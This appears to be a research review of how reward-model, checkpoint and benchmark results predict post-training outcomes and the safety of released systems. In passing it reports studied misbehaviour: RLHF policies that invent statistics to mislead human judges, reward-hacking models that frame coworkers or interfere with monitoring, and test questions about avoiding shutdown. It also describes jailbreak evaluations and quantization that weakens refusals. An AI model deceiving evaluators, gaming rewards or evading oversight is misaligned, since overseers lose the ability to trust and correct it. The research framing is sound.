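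They report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the votes. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes across these nine reward models.

### How much weight 0.77 can bear

With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 was also selected from 74 combinations of measure and category in the main comparison, all set against the same nine Arena Scores. With nine points, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.67 or below −0.67 about one time in 20, so about four of 74 useless measures would reach that level. Accuracy is a sensible candidate, and its correlation probably isn't due to chance alone, but the exact figure is likely to be too high. The 0.80 from the weaker categories is likely to be too high as well, since it involved a further choice among cut-offs.

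The result depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracy and trained the top two policies. Without them, the correlation between accuracy on votes and Arena Score drops from 0.71 to 0.28, while the correlation for accuracy on MATH problems drops from 0.75 to about 0.6. Four of the paper's authors also worked on Athene. Blind voting rules out the obvious kind of bias, but two reward models from one team probably have a lot in common and shouldn't count as two independent successes. Dropping the best two also narrows the range of the data, which can itself lower a correlation, so these data can't show whether 0.71 or 0.28 is the better estimate.

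Reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies that score very differently. The two InternLM2 reward models differ by one percentage point in accuracy on votes, but their policies differ by 31 points out of a total range of 44.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one base model and one algorithm, and that online methods such as PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. The choice of algorithm matters because their version of DPO uses only the order in which the reward model ranks 16 responses. As with best-of-N, reward variance therefore has no effect, and in theory accuracy should matter most. All the responses also came from the starting model, which left much less room for overoptimization.

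The training prompts were also unusually well matched to the votes, since most came from the same website. A developer whose users ask different questions from those in the training data should expect a weaker link. Accuracy on real votes is still a reasonable first filter for a developer who uses DPO on prompts like those of its users. The experiment provides no evidence that the 0.77 would hold for a PPO run.

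### Later tests with people

No later study appears to have repeated the whole design, which combined several reward models, one policy and blind human votes, but two come close in different ways.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a blind comparison between one policy trained with reinforcement learning and the model it started from. By majority vote, human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the starting model in 8.7%, and rated the rest as ties. Four language model judges, also by majority vote, preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the starting model in 13.3%. Excluding ties, people preferred the trained policy 85% of the time and the judges 83%, so the human and automatic results agree. But the annotators were not experts, the sample was small, and the paper presents the result only as a diagnostic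 check. Testing a single policy also can't show whether a better reward model would have trained a better policy.

The other study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), took place in a live product. Researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely a user was to give a response a "Love" reaction. They used it to score ten successive versions of an assistant on a fixed set of prompts, then tested those versions on users. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of Love reactions.

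This figure is much higher than 0.77, but it comes from an easier task. The reward model scored responses from candidates that already existed, whereas Frick and colleagues wanted to know in advance which reward model would train the best policy. The reward model also predicted the same reaction it had learned from. The paper warns that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model.

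### Length and formatting in the votes

All of these studies measure approval, and people may approve of an answer for reasons that don't help them. Length is the easiest of these reasons to check. Frick and colleagues included a dummy reward model that always prefers the longer response, and it predicted 59.8% of the older votes, more than Nemotron, OffsetBias or Skywork-Gemma. On the votes where the shorter response had won, the dummy model was right only 6% of the time. Nemotron was the most accurate on those votes, at 63%, but the policy trained with it had the lowest Arena Score.

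About five sixths of the largest gain on Chatbot Arena came from something other than response length and markdown formatting. Frick and colleagues refitted the scores with the length and formatting of each response as extra terms in the regression, which separates their influence from the rest of a model's appeal. The best policy's lead over the starting model shrank from 38 points to 32, or from a 55.4% win rate to 54.6%. InternLM2-7B's lead over the larger InternLM2 model stayed at 31 points.

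The regression adjusts only for length and markdown, so it leaves in the effects of a confident tone, flattery and other features. It can also remove a real benefit when an answer is longer because it covers something the other one left out.

### Approval and correctness

A more serious worry is that voters can't tell whether an answer is right. The median participant in the Arena experiment voted once, and the website has no record of what happened when people relied on the answer they chose.

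Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with tasks that have known answers. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who trained reward models on flipped labels.) In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other task was competitive programming. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and had people judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten programming students had ten minutes per program. All of them were paid more for correct judgments, which gave them more reason to be careful than visitors to a voting website have.

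One version of the reading task used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, and the other used one trained on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that people checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
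|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't account for the rise. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, including made-up statistics, and kept their arguments consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

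Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. These problems weaken what looks like strong evidence that human approval can rise without any benefit to the user. The training cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length, and GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what was left. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could improve only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original set-up, the policy learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

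They then repeated the version based on general preferences with whole passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Cutting the passages short again returned accuracy to near chance, although even then the true score no longer fell as the proxy rose. For programming, they found milder versions of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, but did not retrain that policy.

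The original team told Chandna and colleagues that it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair description of many judges, but the original paper doesn't mention the cuts and presents its training as standard practice. Its results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. In the corrected run, a reward model trained on general human preferences produced a large gain in correctness, which supports using such preferences as a training signal.

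The repeat used no human evaluators, so it doesn't change the original human measurements. In the original experiment, people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained policies, even with money at stake. This happened when the policy lacked the information to answer and the judges had too little time to check. Users can be in the same position, for example when an assistant has read only part of a long document and they haven't read it themselves. On such questions, a gain in votes is weak evidence that the model has become more useful. An Arena Score averages these questions with ones where the voter could see at once which answer was better.

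## Experiments that follow a gain from one training stage to the next

The Chatbot Arena voters judged policies straight after DPO. Many developers would train such a policy further, which might erase its lead. Rufus-Air lost its gain on SWE-bench Verified in later stages, but a single run can't show how common this is. Some researchers therefore take several checkpoints that differ in one early stage, train them all through the same later stages, and check whether the checkpoint that was best at first is still best.

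### The score after supervised fine-tuning

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) tested the common assumption that the best checkpoint after SFT will also be best after reinforcement learning. They point out that separate teams often run the two stages in industry, so the SFT team has its own score to maximise.

The researchers trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then with RLVR, using GRPO. They varied the number of SFT examples, the choice of examples, and the number of passes over them, and kept the reinforcement learning the same within each series. They scored the models after SFT and again after RLVR by average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem. The project used more than a million GPU hours.

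In a series built on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning (a correlation of about 0.66). In the experiments with flipped labels, reward model accuracy predicted PPO results about equally well. A developer who always picks the top SFT checkpoint will therefore tend to get a fairly good final model, but often not the best one.

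Eight passes over the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples took four times the compute of two passes and gave a higher SFT score, but a visibly worse result after reinforcement learning. Some repetition did help, since in most experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Short examples had a similar effect. With the same SFT budget, training on the shortest solutions raised the score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower final score. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions are close to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily and gains less of the reasoning ability that the next stage builds on.

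With Qwen3-4B, the SFT score did not predict the final score. Adding more SFT examples raised the SFT score substantially but did not change the final score. Repeating the examples over several passes lowered the final score below what reinforcement learning achieved without any SFT.

The best checkpoint can also depend on its intended use. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) built reward models from successive checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B. Starting from the SFT checkpoint instead of the base model raised the RewardBench score by 15.5%, but starting from a later checkpoint lowered it by 3% to 5%, even though DPO had made Tulu a better assistant.

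### Why pass@k predicts better

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, a researcher samples n attempts, counts the c correct ones and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 4 of 256 attempts right has a pass@1 of only 1.6%, but its pass@64 is 69%.

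An extreme example shows why this matters for reinforcement learning. Checkpoint A always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60. Checkpoint B solves every problem in 20% of its attempts. A has the higher pass@1, at 40% against 20%, but its pass@64 is still 40%, while B's is almost 100%. A's responses to any one problem are all correct or all wrong, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. With groups of 16 responses, about 97% of B's groups contain at least one success, and training can make those successes more common, so B could overtake A quickly.

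The other predictor is held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts worked solutions it did not train on. With more passes of SFT, benchmark accuracy kept improving, but this loss eventually rose sharply. Models with a high loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting. A model that has memorised one way of solving each problem may still get many answers right, but it assigns little probability to other correct solutions, and its attempts probably vary too little for reinforcement learning to find better ones.

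The table shows the rank correlation of each measure, taken after SFT, with the score after reinforcement learning.

| What varied in SFT | Starting model | SFT score (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
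| | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The table has gaps because held-out loss can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of examples. A model more easily predicts solutions written in the style it was trained on, whatever its potential.

Pass@64 ranks checkpoints very well, but it predicts their final scores less reliably. The researchers fitted a straight line to half of the checkpoints and used it to predict the final scores of the other half. For Mistral, when the number of examples and passes varied, the R-squared was 0.29 with the SFT score, 0.57 with pass@64 and 0.79 with held-out loss. The standard error for pass@64 was 0.32, so its advantage over the SFT score is uncertain in this case.

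The table also leaves out Qwen3-4B, whose final scores were so close together that Kang and colleagues reported its results only as illustrations. The high correlations thus come from the two models for which the choice of SFT data made a clear difference, and a developer doesn't know in advance whether it will for a new model.

Sampling 64 or more attempts per problem to measure pass@64 takes a lot of compute, but much less than a reinforcement learning run, which took up to five days. But pass@64 only works where a program can check the answers and guessing rarely succeeds. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guesses would give a pass@64 of practically 100%. No comparable measure exists for advice or conversation. Kang and colleagues measured pass@64 on the same seven benchmarks as the final score, so they showed that it predicts results on those tests but didn't try it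 on any other kind of work.

### Checkpoints from early in pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning earlier in training, to each checkpoint they saved while pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone worked as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

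Bansal and colleagues report that the higher a checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning, the higher its pass@k afterwards. They suggest using pass@k to predict, with little compute, whether reinforcement learning will work. But they give no correlation coefficient, and their checkpoints run from barely trained to fully trained. Nearly every measure of ability improves over that range.

A better checkpoint also didn't necessarily gain more from reinforcement learning. A model four times as large, pretrained on the same data, scored higher on harder mathematics problems both before and after reinforcement learning, but it improved no more than the small model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased its improvement.

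For some early checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning failed to improve the model under some random seeds. The main results cover only the runs that worked. Runs from the same checkpoint started with the same pass@k, so pass@k could not have predicted which of them would fail.

Their results also suggest why SFT can leave a model with less room to improve. Reinforcement learning without SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. SFT also lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, a loss that the mathematics scores did not show, while reinforcement learning left that average almost unchanged.

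A user normally sees one response, so pass@1 is closer to what the user gets. Pass@32 matters more if another round of training will follow. The better of two checkpoints can therefore depend on whether the developer plans to release it or train it further.

### When every attempt fails

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses an artificial task to test whether reinforcement learning can help three small models that never seemed to succeed beforehand. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each test problem requires a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu trained checkpoints that could perform each operation almost perfectly but had never seen the two combined.

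None of these checkpoints solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still solved none, but Gemma-3-1B got 48% of its attempts right. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

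A pass@64 of zero is therefore weak evidence that training will fail, particularly if the researcher measured it on problems not used in training. A little SFT on the missing combinations was the more dependable remedy. After 100 such examples, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 6% of attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. Qu acknowledges that real reasoning tasks don't divide so neatly into known operations.

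### Predicting from earlier runs

A developer who has already trained one model from a given base can also use that model as evidence. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) collected eighteen post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter base models to study which individual problems each run would improve. Most of the runs were public reinforcement learning checkpoints from different groups.

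The main analysis covers competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. Of the two base models, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 156 such problems and Qwen2.5-Math had 249. For each problem, Duan calculated the gain, meaning the pass rate after training minus the pass rate before.

A weak prediction may come from a poor predictor or from a target that is mostly random. To separate the two, Duan estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach. The method splits the runs into two halves and correlates their average gains across problems. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all runs is

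R = 2r / (1 + r)

and the ceiling is the square root of R. For Qwen2.5-Math, the ceiling was 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between halves. The ceiling for the other base model was 0.89. Independent runs therefore agree to a large extent about which problems improve, despite different data and algorithms.

The signals available before training included the base model's pass rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's pass rate. The best signal or combination of signals explained only 30% and 24% of the explainable variation in gains. The gains of a single existing checkpoint predicted the gains of a new run better than these signals did.

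| Predictor of a new run's gains | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| One existing checkpoint from another family of runs | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| All signals available before training, combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best single signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Part of the checkpoint's advantage is an artefact, because both gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's pass rate, and an error in that estimate shifts both in the same direction. With separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The best base-model signal then reached 0.28 and 0.16, so the checkpoint's correlations were still higher, but by less on the distilled model.

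The weak result for the base model's pass rate doesn't contradict Kang's pass@64 results. Range restriction probably explains much of the weakness, because Duan looked only at problems that the base model rarely solved. Kang's team compared whole checkpoints, whose averages cover problems ranging from never solved to always solved.

Duan also found that the same signals explained 54% and 58% of the explainable variation in final accuracy, about twice their share for gains. A problem that was relatively easy beforehand usually stays relatively easy, so predicting final accuracy is partly predicting that things will stay as they were. The relationship that Bansal's team plotted benefits from the same persistence.

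Which problems improve depends strongly on the base model. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. A developer can learn a lot from an earlier run on the same base model, but probably much less from runs on a different one. Even on the same base model, more than half of the variation in a single run's gains was specific to that run.

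### Alignment that starts in pretraining

The experiments so far have measured improvement as an increase in correct answers. Good behaviour might carry over differently, because later training on mathematics or code does not directly reward it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text about AI systems in a model's pretraining data and tested whether the effect lasted through later training. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly (third) or well (fourth) in high-stakes situations.

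The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action might, for example, help the AI avoid a shutdown or gain resources. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not about those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

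| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained, though this figure is rough because the base models had a different prompt.

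The ranking of the other models changed. The version trained on text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but it ended up better than the version trained on ordinary text. A developer who discarded the worst-behaved checkpoint before post-training would have lost the better of those two. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text about bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. They trained each version only once, and their error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not different runs, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the reversal.

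Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout pretraining. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% with the late addition and 13.2% with examples throughout, and the late addition used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

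It's less clear how well the effect would persist in a commercial model. The post-training safety data was mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and had little to do with shutdown or power-seeking. Training on it was therefore unlikely to change the models' answers on this test, which made it easier for the effect to persist. Tice and colleagues also used no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Their test involved choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and they acknowledge that their models were too weak to attempt long tasks.

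### Safety training that later stages weaken

Safety training added after pretraining seems to be more fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model that gets past them continues as it would have without that training. Another is "elasticity", a model's tendency to return towards the behaviour it learned from its much larger pretraining data. Elasticity would also help explain why the effect of Tice's documents lasted.

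How well a model's safety survives later training depends heavily on the kind of training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models from the Qwen2.5 family before and after training on reasoning tasks. They used 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets and classified the responses as harmful or not with an automated classifier. On average, the rate of harmful responses rose by 25 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fell by 3 points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

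Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety, and they offer a theoretical reason. The policy that maximises the RLVR objective multiplies the probability of each way of responding by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success and β is the KL coefficient. For any one prompt, the share of safe responses then changes by

Cov(s, exp(g/β)) / average of exp(g/β)

where s is the chance that a response is safe. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and nothing changes. This works for each prompt separately. But a language model shares its weights across prompts, so training on mathematics can still change how it responds to a request for help with a crime, and the formula doesn't cover that.

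The reported fall in the average rate of harmful responses comes entirely from two of the six RLVR runs. Both started from a mathematics-specialised base model that had little safety training to lose and gave harmful responses to about 60% of the prompts, and both lowered that rate. In the other four runs, the rate rose by between 0.6 and 4 points.

The fairest comparison uses the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These rates combine all five datasets.

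| Model | Later training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 9.8% |
| Cho's 32B model | RLVR on mathematics | 13.8% |
| OpenThinker-32B | SFT on reasoning | 25.0% |
| s1.1-32B | SFT on reasoning | 44.1% |

RLVR did some damage here, but far less than SFT. The comparison covers one RLVR model and two SFT models, which other teams had trained on their own data, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the method. The two SFT models differ by 19 points, more than the gap between the RLVR model and OpenThinker.

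Restoring safety afterwards can undo some of the gain in reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a two-sided regression, in which reasoning training weakens safety and retraining for safety weakens reasoning. The loss in reasoning again seems to depend on the choice of data. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), SFT on the STAR-1 safety dataset left reasoning scores about the same, while two other safety datasets lowered them noticeably, especially on hard competition mathematics. Developers therefore need to test both reasoning and safety after adding either kind of stage.

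### Direct questions and other tests of behaviour

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The training was also shorter and simpler than in a commercial pipeline. Every experiment's final measure was a test score, usually from automatically graded answers to single questions, and none of them measured whether the final model was more useful to anyone. Single questions are a particularly poor substitute for agent tasks, which may involve many steps and many opportunities to misbehave.

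Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that a model's answers to questions can make it look better than it is. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used reinforcement learning to train open models on programming tasks designed to allow reward hacking, then tested whether the models had become misaligned in ways unrelated to programming.

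The models that learned to cheat gave misaligned responses to between 0% and 12% of a set of alignment questions. On Frame Colleague, a test of whether a model would incriminate a coworker, the rate reached 71% in one run, though the same model had given misaligned responses to only 10.5% of the alignment questions.

Two runs of one 7-billion-parameter model scored 65% and 39% on Frame Colleague, though they differed only in the random seed. A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored between 0% and 4% on that test but between 14% and 18% on a test of interfering with monitoring. So a test that revealed a problem in one model could miss it in another, and the average over six tests, which never exceeded 15%, made the problem look fairly mild in all of them. Golechha and colleagues chose most of the checkpoints from the point where reward hacking peaked, so the rates don't show how often ordinary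 training produces such behaviour.

The programming stage came last in these runs. A commercial developer might follow it with more alignment training and then check the result with questions like the ones above. If that training improved the model's answers more than its behavior on a test like Frame Colleague, the check would lead the developer to overestimate how much the training had repaired.

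## Comparisons of the model tested with the system released

So far, "the final model" has meant the weights at the end of training. Users interact with a released system, and the weights are only one part of it. After the last evaluation, a developer may train the model a little further, rewrite its system prompt, connect it to tools or add filters. A hosting company may compress the weights to save memory, and a router may send some requests to a cheaper model. All of this can change again after release. A test result may therefore be accurate for the system tested, but that system may not be the one people use.

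### The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, reproduced in software developer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). That score was for an "experimental chat version", not the weights that people could download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post embedded in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

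A few days earlier, LMArena had published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers in them as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which LMArena announced a policy change and said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Willison also quotes a later interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that tuning a version for the top of the leaderboard had been relatively easy and that the released model had no such tuning.

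Voters preferred the experimental version, but people who used the released weights never got that gain. It is less clear how much they lost, because a rank doesn't measure the size of a difference, and the experimental version's habits may have won votes without making its answers more useful. The released model was also not weak by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page puts it 15th of the 101 models then on its general capability index.

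A leaderboard score can overstate a model's quality even when the provider releases the version it tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, reports that a handful of providers privately tested several versions on Chatbot Arena, 27 in one case, and could retract scores they didn't want. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. Suppose the 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 10 points, as in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. The standard error is then about 5 points, and the highest score will on average be two standard errors too high, or 10 points, which is about a quarter of the largest gain that Frick and colleagues measured.

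Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove this exaggeration. It would not help if the provider chose the version that Arena voters liked best but its own users want something else.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and promised improvements, but disputed some of the facts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, while LMArena put it at 40.9%. The disagreement matters for judging who gained from the leaderboard's rules, but it doesn't affect the statistical problem of choosing the best of several scores.

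### Compressed weights

Developers usually evaluate a model with each weight stored as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits. A 4-bit copy needs only about a quarter of the memory, so people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone usually use one, often made by a third party.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The other used 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether the models would continue it. Another language model judged compliance, and the table gives the change in compliance rate in percentage points.

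| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Reply already begun | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only the 6.2 and 10.3 figures are statistically significant. Kaya's own labels gave 19.4 points for the first, but with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The Llama copy looks safer than the original, which complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts. But the copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so some users with legitimate questions would get less help from it.

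A standard quality check would not have predicted these changes. Kaya measured how much worse each copy was at predicting the original model's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4, the format that did worst on this measure, hardly changed how often Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply that had already begun. Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format, did not change this rate in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

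Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Random noise as large as the rounding error moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling the errors scaled the change roughly in proportion. The effect depends on the specific errors in each copy, so results from one 4-bit copy of a model are a poor guide to how another will behave.

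*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses. It covers 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine of the versions, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit compression. A developer who tested safety only when quality had dropped would have approved all nine.

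The quality measures may be part of the problem. The version whose refusal rate fell 68 points also gained 8 points on BERTScore, which compares a response with a reference text, and rounding a model's weights is unlikely to have improved its writing that much. Language models produced all the safety labels. A second judge agreed with the first on 90% of the responses it checked and confirmed all nine cases.

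The two studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused plainly worded harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's default 4-bit copy complied with jailbreaks less often. The studies used different compression methods and prompts, and either difference could explain the conflict. Users apparently can't tell from a label such as "4-bit" whether a copy will comply with harmful requests more or less often than the original.

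Hosts can also save memory without changing the weights, by compressing the KV cache, the working memory a model builds up as it reads a prompt and writes a response. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the share of a model's refusals that then turn into compliance. For six open models, this share was 1% to 10% with an 8-bit cache, 0.4% to 20% with a 4-bit cache, and 50% to 96% with a 2-bit cache.

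Average rates can hide such changes. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B stopped refusing 20% of the requests it had refused before, but its overall refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% because it began to refuse other requests. Kaya found a smaller effect of the same kind with 8-bit weights, where the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts but the overall rate hardly changed.

These shifts are as large as some effects of training. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, RLVR raised a 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses by 4 points. The models and prompts differ too much for a precise comparison, but a hosting company's choice of format could plausibly undo or exceed the effect of a whole training stage. Both quantization studies used small models, and larger ones may tolerate rounding better.

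### System prompts and the four levels of evidence

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a claim about alignment should state the level of its evidence. They distinguish four:

- Model-level evidence concerns the model itself, for example how a developer trained it.
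- Response-level evidence comes from scoring the model's outputs on fixed inputs.
- Interaction-level evidence concerns the exchange with a user, such as whether the model asks for missing details.
- Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system in use, with its own users, tasks and human oversight.

By this scheme, nearly every experiment described so far gives response-level evidence. Even the Chatbot Arena votes mostly do, since conversations there average only 1.3 turns.

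Vishwarupe and colleagues support their position with an audit and an experiment. For the audit, two outside coders scored sixteen benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and the original RewardBench, from 0 to 2 on each of eight aspects of interaction. None earned any credit for verification support, which means testing whether the system helps a user check its answer. Only one, the customer service benchmark τ-bench, earned a point for letting the user steer how the model does a task.

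The coders agreed closely, so the audit is good evidence about what these benchmarks measure. It can't show that the missing aspects matter or that existing scores fail to predict them. A model that does well on factual questions might also be better at helping users check its answers, but the audit did not test for this correlation.

The experiment varied the system prompt while keeping each model the same. Three models answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each of four prompts, for a total of 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain. The other three told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored the transcripts. The table gives the average score for verification support, from 0 to 2,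 on the 12 questions that left out important details.

| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Vishwarupe and colleagues call GPT-4o "saturated", but its score was near the bottom of the scale. Llama scored lower with the verification prompt than without it, although the differences between its four scores were not statistically significant.

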